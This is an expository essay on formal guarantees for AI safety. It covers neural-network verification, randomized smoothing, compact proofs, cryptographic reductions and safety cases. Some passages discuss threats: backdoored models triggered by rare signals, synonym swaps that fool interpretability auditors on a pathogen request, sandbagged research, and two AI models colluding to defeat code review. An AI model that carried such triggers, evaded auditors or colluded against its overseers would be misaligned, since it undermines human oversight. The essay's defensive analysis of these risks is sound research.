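Suppose we want to prove that y is never positive when x is between −2 and 2. *Bound propagation* works out the range of possible values at each layer from the range at the layer before. Here a lies between 0 and 2, and b lies between 0 and 3, so y is at most 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property because it allows a = 2 and b = 0 together. That can't happen, since a = 2 requires x = 2, and b = 0 requires x to be −1 or less.

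Better verifiers track how each neuron depends on x by bounding it with straight lines. In this range, a is never above (x + 2)/2 and b is never below (x + 1)/2. Subtracting the second bound from the first cancels x and gives y ≤ 1/2. This bound is much closer, but it still doesn't prove the property, and no other choice of lines gives a better one.

The verifier can then split the problem into two cases:

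- If x is negative, a is 0. Since b is never negative, y is at most 0.
- If x is zero or more, a = x and b = x + 1, so y = −1.

Together these cases prove the property, but every neuron that might be either on or off can double the number of cases. A network with 300 such neurons has 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. In practice, verifiers compute new bounds after each split and drop any case where the bounds prove the property, a method called *branch and bound*. This often saves a great deal of work, but in the worst case the number of cases still grows exponentially with the number of such neurons.

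### From aircraft networks to VNN-COMP

Much of this work began with ACAS Xu, a version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It has 45 small networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers describing the two aircraft and recommends a turn. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier based on the simplex method for solving linear inequalities. Reluplex lets a neuron's values temporarily break the ReLU rule, tries to repair them, and splits into cases only when the repairs keep failing. One property it checked was that the network doesn't report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

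*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In the July 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors (GPUs). It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. That share slightly overstates its ability, since almost a third of the questions were about networks with only about 4,000 parameters. Its results varied a lot between types of network.

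| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | An invariant holds in every state | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is suitable in given situations | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Power-grid predictions | 4,000–680,000 | Physical limits are not badly exceeded | 62 | 6 | 69 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness | 123 | 0 | 200 |
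| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Local robustness | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Local robustness | 18 | 0 | 18 |

VGG16 was the largest network in the competition, and the winner proved all 18 properties for it. Some properties allowed only a single pixel to change, while others allowed changes to all 150,528 input values. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but were much harder to verify. *Transformers*, the design behind today's language models, contain more complicated functions than ReLU. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. But the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these questions, had removed most of those with known counterexamples, so the competition might not have caught a tool that wrongly reported a proof. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere, so 123 is the safer figure.

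The controller certificates are the most encouraging for guaranteed safe AI. They require a learned function to act as an invariant over a whole range of states, which is what ARIA's programme aims to achieve for power grids. So far, though, the systems certified this way have only two to six state variables.

Networks are easier to verify if developers train them with verification in mind, but this can reduce accuracy. One classifier in the competition labeled 84% of ordinary test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66% of the images that the label would stay correct if each brightness value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57% and 35%.

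A verification result also depends on the verifier being correct. Verifiers don't yet have to produce proofs that a separate program can check, though Ladner and colleagues describe this as a longer-term goal. Claude Code did most of the work on Vibecheck, the second-place tool, over two months. Vibecheck settled 3,108 questions without a recorded error, which is impressive but doesn't prove that the tool is sound.

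### Language models

Verifiers have not come close to verifying a whole modern language model. One obstacle is the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 32,000 *tokens* (words or parts of words), there are about 10^90 sequences of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that, in the worst case, a verifier treating the model as a black box would have to try every sequence. It argues that practical verification needs a structured set of inputs, such as all strings that match a certain pattern.

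Memory also limits the size of network that can be verified, because standard bound propagation requires the network's parameters and the coefficients of its bounds to fit on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, spread both across several GPUs by adapting methods used to train large models. This should make it possible to verify larger networks, but the bounds will still tend to get looser with every layer.

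Researchers have proved facts about parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certified statements about attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. The statements cover the first two layers of GPT-2 and the second layer of a larger version. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and has 124 million parameters, while the largest models today have trillions. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) also work on GPT-2 one layer at a time, because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model".

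### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* gives a statistical guarantee and works for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. We run the network on many copies of an image x, each with random noise added to every brightness value, and take the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Suppose the network gives a noisy copy the label "stop sign" with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the centre of the noise moves by d too. But the old and new noise overlap, so the probability of "stop sign" can fall only to

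Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its middle. This is more than one half, and the label is therefore the same, as long as

d < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved this in 2019. For example, suppose σ is 0.25, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the network calls all of 1,000 noisy copies a stop sign. Then, with 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.993 and no change of length up to about 0.6 can alter the label. A change of that length could shift a single brightness value by about 0.6, but if it were spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a VGG16 image, it would shift each by less than half a step on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

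The guarantee applies to the noisy procedure, not the original network, so a company would have to deploy the noisy version and pay for the extra runs. The noise must be independent and follow the assumed bell curve, and there is a small chance that the sample was misleading. The image can come from anywhere, even from an attacker, as long as the attacker can't predict the noise.

This is an advantage over *conformal prediction*, another statistical method, which two VNN-COMP tools offer. Its usual guarantee assumes that new inputs resemble random draws from the same source as the samples, but an attacker can choose inputs that don't.

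### Rounding errors in verified networks

Many verifiers model arithmetic as exact, but chips round numbers. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes out as 0, because the format cannot store 100,000,001. Doing the subtraction first gives the correct answer, 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers, and that order varies between chips and software libraries. A proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the real machine, as with the payment controller on the 8-bit chip.

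Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can use this gap. Their method efficiently found inputs that broke a verifier's robustness claims about a network someone else had trained. They also built networks that caused a different kind of verifier to give wrong results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that the exact version of a network is the wrong thing to verify because nobody deploys it.

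A verifier can allow for rounding by widening its bounds, and one VNN-COMP tool, PyRAT, does so when it runs on ordinary processors. But the allowance has to cover the chip and software that people will use to run the network. The competition checks counterexamples by running them on one fixed version of a standard program, and Ladner and colleagues accept that borderline cases might give different results on other setups. Rounding probably matters only for inputs very close to a boundary when the network's developer is honest, but it matters more when the network comes from someone who wants the verifier to be wrong.

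### Compact proofs

Understanding how a network works might reduce the number of cases a verifier has to consider. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithm a network has learned. They trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all and prove each model's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the models.

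They found that the models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy the number that gets the most. Because the order of the numbers hardly matters, a proof can consider only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and derive a bound for all the rest. Proofs that rely more on this explanation of the models can be shorter, but they guarantee lower accuracy.

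| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention and direct paths | 2^21 | 61.0% |

Trying every input takes about four million times as much computation as the proof with a 95.3% bound. The shorter proofs guarantee lower accuracy because the explanation of the model is incomplete. What it leaves out looks like noise and has little effect in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of noise from different parts of the model. With one crude simplification, the guaranteed accuracy fell to about 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues consider this build-up of unexplained error a key challenge for the method, and it would presumably be far worse in a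 model with a hundred layers.

These bounds also concern average accuracy on random inputs. A model guaranteed to be 95.3% accurate could still be wrong on nearly 800,000 inputs, and an attacker would need to find only one of them.

Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to small networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. Their proofs ran three times as fast as trying every input, a much smaller speedup than in the earlier work, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations, since a more faithful explanation gives a better bound and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. This may become their main use, because an explanation of part of a model can be worth checking even if nobody can prove anything about the whole model.

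### Turning a network into code

Tegmark and Omohundro would go further and replace the network with ordinary code. In 2024 Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues built a system that does this for small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and update an internal state. The system first simplifies the network. It then tries to represent the internal states as whole numbers or bits, searches for a formula that computes each new state from the old one, and writes the result as a Python program. It succeeded on 32 of 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers.

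Engineers can then verify the program with the usual tools. The main advantage of this approach is that if they deploy the program and discard the network, they don't have to prove that the two are equivalent, because the safety proof is about the program. If they keep the network, they need a proof that it always matches the program, which brings back all the difficulties of verifying a network.

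Converting a network into code helps with a proof only if the conversion finds a structure that the proof can use, such as an invariant. Code that merely writes out the network's arithmetic would have the same billions of unexplained numbers. It is easy to believe that a usable structure exists for binary addition, but much harder to believe that one exists for writing an essay or judging whether a plan is wise.

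Both compact proofs and conversion depend on understanding networks in detail, and the largest laboratories have become less ambitious about reaching that understanding. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work. Lindsey explains that safety work needs interpretability now, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team now favours research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

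In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata is hopeful about detailed explanations. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that researchers misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If this is right, it would help a lot with explanations, but a proof would also have to bound what the remaining neurons do.

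### Deception and harmful goals

None of these proofs shows that a network is honest or that it has no harmful goals. The closest VNN-COMP problems involve two small classifiers that screen messages to a chatbot. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, which EU law requires chatbots to disclose. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the property to be proved is that the classifier recognises every point in a box around the paraphrases of one question. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these properties and refuted 662 across both classifiers, although some of the counterexamples may be points that no real sentence produces. A proof shows only that the classifier recognises the question, and the chatbot could still lie in its answer.

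Local robustness does not rule out deception, because a model that always gives the same deceptive answer is robust. It also would not expose a model that behaves well until its input contains a rare signal. A verifier could prove the model robust around every test input, but inputs with the signal would fall outside the regions those proofs cover.

A proof that no input can make the model issue a certain command would be much stronger. But if a program can recognise the command, using a gatekeeper to block it is far easier than proving that the network never produces it. A proof about the network would be most valuable for behaviour that a gatekeeper can't recognise, such as a plausible lie or deliberately poor research. Nobody yet knows how to write a specification for such behaviour, or for harm in general.

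Interpretability could in principle supply a property to verify. If researchers found an internal feature that was active whenever a model was deceiving someone, a verifier could try to prove that the feature stays off. People often look for such features in an *interpretable replacement network*, a second network that imitates part of the model using features with readable labels. Ladner and Althoff show how easily the most active features can change. In one of their examples, a request about growing a pathogen activated features for the biological sense of "culture". Swapping in a synonym made features about workplace culture the strongest, and an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

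Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to bound how far the replacement can differ from the real layer when words are swapped for synonyms. Training the replacement with verification in mind reduced this bound by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2. But only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proved to stay among the strongest. Ladner and Althoff attribute this largely to GPT-2, whose next-word prediction changed in 21% of cases when a single word was swapped for a synonym. A more robust model might do better, but a proof that the deception feature stays off would still depend on researchers having found the right feature.

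## Comparing guarantees by the assumptions they rest on

A proof about a deception feature would depend on researchers being right about what the feature represents. The payment proof depends on the size of a chip's counter, and the car's certificate depends on the car's brakes. Anyone choosing between such guarantees would want to know which one assumes the least. Logicians can often make this comparison for theorems, because reverse mathematics shows which axioms each theorem needs. Cryptographers have tried to do something similar for security claims for more than forty years, so their experience is a good test of whether people can rank safety guarantees by their assumptions.

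### A reduction

Nobody can prove outright that the usual ciphers are hard to break, so cryptographers prove *reductions*, which are theorems that a scheme is secure if a stated mathematical problem is hard. The proof shows how to turn any successful attack on the scheme into a method for solving the problem.

The encryption scheme Michael Rabin published in 1979 is an example. The receiver picks two large primes, keeps them secret and publishes their product n. To encrypt a number m, the sender squares it, divides by n and sends the remainder. Someone who knows the primes can find the square roots of that remainder and so recover m.

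Suppose an attacker has a program that finds a square root of any such remainder. The attacker can then use it to factor n. They choose a random number r, square it, and give the program the remainder. The remainder normally has four square roots below n, which form two pairs: r and n − r, and t and n − t. Nothing in the remainder shows which root the attacker started from, so half the time the program returns t or n − t. If it returns t, then

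t² − r² = (t − r)(t + r)

is a multiple of n, but neither bracket is. So t − r shares exactly one of the two primes with n, and Euclid's method for common divisors finds it quickly. (The same works for n − t.) For example, if n is 77 and r is 10, the remainder is 23. If the program returns 45, then 45 − 10 = 35, and the largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7. If the program returns r or n − r, the attacker tries again with a new r.

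So if factoring is hard, no such program exists. The argument works like the relative consistency proof for geometry, except that it translates an attack into a factoring method rather than one contradiction into another. Neither proof gives any reason to believe its premise.

Reductions also partially rank assumptions by strength. Anyone who can factor the modulus n can break RSA, but nobody knows whether breaking RSA requires factoring. "RSA is hard to break" is therefore at least as strong an assumption as "factoring is hard", and possibly stronger. For many other pairs of problems, nobody knows a reduction in either direction.

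Cryptographers have therefore looked for other ways to compare assumptions. *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (Naor, 2003) proposes classifying them by how easily a public challenge could expose a false one. The assumption that factoring is hard does well by this standard, because anyone can publish a large number and see whether someone factors it. *Cryptographic Assumptions* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2015) argues that assumptions should be independent of the schemes that rely on them.

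### What Koblitz and Menezes object to

Rabin's reduction covers an attacker who only listens. If the attacker can also get the receiver to decrypt a message and reveal the result, they can send the square of a random r, receive a square root, and half the time use it to factor the modulus n and read everything. This efficient attack uses the same steps that proved the scheme secure against a listener. Ranking guarantees by their assumptions alone would miss this weakness, because it ignores how much each guarantee covers.

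*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) reviews fifteen years of such problems. It divides a security proof into the description of the protocol, the definition of the attacker, the assumptions and the proof itself, and gives examples of failures in each.

Bluetooth pairing is a clear case of a proof about the wrong protocol. When two devices pair, each sends the other a point with coordinates x and y. Both devices then display a six-digit code, and the owner confirms that the codes match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this was secure. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann found that an attacker between the devices could replace both y coordinates with 0. The codes still matched, because the devices calculated them from the x coordinates only. With 25% probability, both devices then agreed on the key 0, which the attacker also knew.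 Lindell's proof had treated each point as a single object and assumed that the code was calculated from the whole point, in which case the codes would almost certainly have differed.

Assumptions can fail too, especially new ones that few people have studied. The designers of one encryption scheme claimed at least 80 bits of security, meaning that an attack should take about 2^80 steps. Other researchers recovered its private keys in 5 minutes for one choice of parameters and 30 minutes for another. Koblitz and Menezes point out that researchers have little incentive to test such assumptions, since the designers can respond to a refutation by proving the scheme secure under a slightly different assumption. Goldwasser and Kalai feared that designers could end up assuming that the scheme itself is secure, in which case the proof would show only that the scheme is secure if it is secure.

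A reduction can also be so loose that it guarantees nothing in practice. Oded Regev proved that an attack on a problem used in lattice cryptography would yield a quantum algorithm for the hardest cases of another problem. According to Koblitz and Menezes, for some reasonable parameters, an attack that takes time T yields only an algorithm that takes time 2^504 · T. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a one-second attack, even if the other problem is as hard as people believe.

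Sometimes two theorems can't be ranked. In 2006 Mihir Bellare published a security proof for NMAC, a method of checking who sent a message. The proof used a pair of messages that must exist but that nobody knows how to find. Some cryptographers regard such proofs as stronger because they cover even attackers who somehow receive hints like this. But the assumption must then hold against those attackers too, which makes it stronger as well. Bellare had tested the assumption only against ordinary attackers, and concluded that NMAC with the MD5 hash function was secure for up to about 2^44 queries. When Koblitz and Menezes allowed for hints, they found a guarantee for at most 2^22 queries, or about four million.

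Koblitz and Menezes collected failures and did not count successes, so their examples don't show how often security proofs mislead people. They object to the term "provable security", which leads people to expect certainty, but they don't reject the proofs themselves. Proofs encourage precision and rule out some types of attack, so testers can concentrate on the rest. Adversaries can use the same information to avoid the attacks that have been ruled out.

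### The lattice results of November 2026

ML-KEM and ML-DSA are American standards for cryptography that should withstand quantum computers. Computers use ML-KEM to agree on a secret key and ML-DSA to sign messages. Both rely on a version of *learning with errors*, the problem of solving a large set of linear equations after somebody has added a small random error to each answer. School algebra would be enough to solve the equations without the errors, but nobody knows a fast method once there are errors and hundreds of unknowns.

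The plain version of the problem needs a big table of coefficients, which makes the keys long. The standards use a structured version, in which a few numbers generate a whole block of the table. Given enough equations, anyone who could solve the plain version could solve the structured one by ignoring the structure. So the assumption that the structured version is hard is at least as strong as the assumption that the plain one is. The standards rely on it because it allows shorter keys. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, had long questioned that choice, and does so again in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026).

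On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm, found by one of its models, that exploits the structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel that includes several cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed two weeks earlier, published its findings the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out some smaller factors, as

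n^(poly(k) · log n)

where n is the size of each structured block, k is the number of blocks, and poly(k) is a polynomial in k. If k stays fixed, this grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n. To see the difference in growth, take n^(log₂ n) on its own. When n doubles from 256 to 512, it rises from 2^64 to 2^81, while 2^n rises from 2^256 to 2^512.

The result weakened the belief that structured problems become much harder for quantum computers as n grows. It did not break the standards, because that simple comparison leaves out enormous factors. Even for the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the panel estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than the best known attacks. The standards also keep n at 256 and raise k for higher security, so they never reach the large n at which the attack would have an advantage. On 3 December,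 NIST (2026), which issues the standards, said it "remains confident" in them.

The panel nevertheless expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but leaves open whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes a Reuters report that Anthropic now has less "long-term confidence" in both. Before the paper appeared, Aaronson wrote that nobody could still consider the structured problems hard for quantum computers. He later added that the practical effect might depend strongly on whether researchers can reduce the overhead that comes from k. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises users of the standards to do nothing for now, since a mistake made while hurriedly replacing keys is a greater risk.

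Ranking by strength worked well here. The stronger assumption, about structured lattices, became less credible, while Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results support their security. But the ranking did not indicate when an attack on structured lattices would appear or how effective it would be. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) had criticised an argument that ML-KEM was low-risk because no known attack exploited its structure to do better than general methods at the sizes in use. The blog called that claim false and objected that it covered only a narrow part of the risk. Even if true, the claim would have covered only known attacks, and five months later a model found a new way to exploit the structure.

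When nobody can say which of two assumptions is safer, engineers can sometimes avoid choosing between them. A *hybrid* combines two schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break both. The guarantee then assumes only that at least one of them is hard to break, which is weaker than either assumption alone. CIRG recommends hybrids, which may also protect against flaws in the older schemes that people would pair with ML-KEM. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. The new standards do not share these weaknesses. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Any reduction proved for the affected schemes is still a valid theorem, but people now have less reason to believe its premise.

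### Joining partial proofs

Verifying a large system takes many proofs, and the conclusion of one is often an assumption of another. *Assume-guarantee reasoning*, which Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy described in 1981 for networks of programs, combines these proofs. Engineers prove that each component will behave as specified if its surroundings behave as assumed.

The payment controller on the 8-bit chip keeps the agent within its allowance as long as no request exceeds 155. Suppose a filter in front of the chip is proved to remove larger requests as long as every request arrives in a standard format. Together, the two proofs show that the agent stays within its allowance if every request arrives in that format and passes through the filter. The filter's guarantee replaces the controller's assumption about request size, and the engineers now have a list of the assumptions that remain.

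Combining conditional guarantees can go wrong when two components depend on each other. Suppose an access controller blocks unauthorised programs if nobody has altered its table of permissions, and the file system keeps that table unaltered if the controller blocks unauthorised programs. Both statements may have valid proofs, but together they don't establish that the table is safe or that the controller blocks unauthorised programs. If an attacker altered the table before the system started, the controller lets the attacker's program in, and the program can go on altering the table. Both conditional statements remain true because both of their conditions are false.

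Engineers can repair the circular argument by turning it into an induction over time steps, with the table's correctness as the invariant. They assume that the table is correct at the start, and prove that if it has been correct up to step n, the controller blocks unauthorised programs at step n + 1, so the table is still correct afterwards.

This repair works for safety properties but not in general for liveness properties. Suppose the controller eventually starts if the file system eventually sends it the table, and the file system eventually sends the table if the controller eventually starts. Both statements are true even if each component waits forever for the other, so they don't prove that the controller ever starts.

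Circular assumptions are more dangerous between AI models. A company might argue that the code one model writes is safe because a second model reviews it honestly, and that the second model is honest because the first has not tampered with it. If the two models collude against the company from the start, both conditional statements can still be true. An induction would need evidence that at least one model was trustworthy at the start, which nobody can yet prove about a trained network.

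### Safety cases

Some assumptions will never have a proof, so a complete argument has to combine proofs with other evidence. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with its evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular surroundings. British regulators have long required them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The developer starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller ones, and gives the evidence for each. For the payment agent, part of it might look like this:

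| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The controller never approves more than 100 in total | Machine-checked proof | A bug in the checker, or a definition of "payment" that omits some transfers |
| Every request that reaches the chip fits in eight bits | Proof about the filter, and tests on the real chip | A way round the filter |
| The bank pays exactly what the controller approves | Daily comparison of the two records | A change to the bank's software |
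| Nobody can alter the controller | Access rules and digital signatures | A stolen key or a broken signature scheme |

A table like this shows a reviewer which claims have proofs and which rely on weaker evidence. It can also expose shared assumptions. For example, adding a second controller makes the company's case look stronger, even though one stolen key may be enough to alter both controllers.

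An argument in this format can still be bad, and a developer could leave out a claim that is hard to support. Reviewers can at least dispute particular steps, as METR did when it accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's risk report but gave less weight to some of the reasons for it.

### Adding up the chances of failure

One might hope to compare guarantees by giving each assumption a probability of being wrong. Suppose a proof shows that a system's failure rate over some period is at most 0.000001, or one in a million, in its world model. Suppose also that the world model has a 5% chance of being wrong, the specification 1% and the checker 0.1%. These figures are invented. If the system causes harm, then either one of those three things was wrong or the rare failure that the proof allows has occurred. The probability of harm is therefore at most the sum:

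0.000001 + 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.061001

or about 6.1%. Mathematicians call this a *union bound*. It does not require the four risks to be independent. If they were, the chance that at least one of them occurred would be 6.04%, so the simple sum is close. The true risk of harm may be much lower, because a mistake in the world model doesn't always hurt anyone.

| Change | New bound |
|---|---|
| None | 6.1001% |
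| Prove a failure rate of zero | 6.1000% |
| Make the checker perfect | 6.0001% |
| Make the specification perfect | 5.1001% |
| Halve the risk that the world model is wrong | 3.6001% |

Halving the world-model risk lowers the bound far more than eliminating all the other risks in the table. The proof is still valuable, because if the company had only test results that left a 10% chance of the program itself failing, the bound would be 16.1%. But once the proved rate is one in a million, reducing it further barely lowers the bound. Time matters too, since running a second checker may take an afternoon, while halving the world-model risk could take years.

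The 5% is the weakest part of the calculation. For brakes, engineers can measure many cars on many roads and estimate how often an assumption fails. An attacker looks for flaws in the model rather than sampling conditions at random, and can use a flaw every time once they have found it. The relevant probability is therefore the chance that a usable flaw exists and that somebody finds it, which rises as attackers get more capable AI. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December "have always existed", but the labs found them only in recent months. Years without a successful attack by people would have been poor evidence about what an AI could find.

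The risk also grows with the number of targets. Koblitz and Menezes note that an attacker with a small chance ε of success against any one user may have about an nε chance of compromising at least one of n users, often for roughly the same effort. If 1,000 companies use the same world model, one flaw may affect all of them. So the sum is useful for deciding what to work on next, but against an adversary it is only as reliable as the guess about the world model.

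### How far the comparison with Hilbert's program holds

A safety guarantee and a relative consistency proof both transfer confidence from an assumption to a conclusion, and both become more valuable when someone shows that a weaker assumption is enough. Safety engineers can also prove something like a reversal, which shows that the guarantee fails under any weaker assumption. In the model of the controller on the 8-bit chip, 155 is the highest limit on each request that preserves the guarantee. If the limit were 156, the agent could spend 100 and then request 156. The new sum would be 256, which the chip stores as 0, so the controller would approve the payment.

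The comparison fails mainly because most safety assumptions are about the world. Whether Peano arithmetic is consistent is a mathematical question, but how hard a car brakes on a wet road has to be measured. Safety assumptions can also become false after deployment, such as when tyres wear out or a bank updates its software, whereas a consistent theory stays consistent.

Attackers can make some of these assumptions false. A program can use Rowhammer to flip bits in memory, and a thief can bribe the person who approves payments, but nobody can make Peano arithmetic inconsistent. Hardness assumptions fall in between, because an attacker can't change how hard it is to factor a number of a given size but can discover that it is easier than everyone thought.

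Safety assumptions are also harder to rank than mathematical theories. The theories that mathematicians normally use can nearly always be ranked by consistency strength, although logicians can construct artificial exceptions. Safety assumptions can be ranked only when one implies the other. A certificate that requires brakes able to slow the car by at least 3 m/s each second assumes less than one that requires 6 m/s. But if one certificate requires an accurate distance sensor and another requires a road map that nobody has falsified, neither assumption implies the other. A buyer has to judge which assumption is more likely to hold where the car will drive, and who might want to make either one fail.
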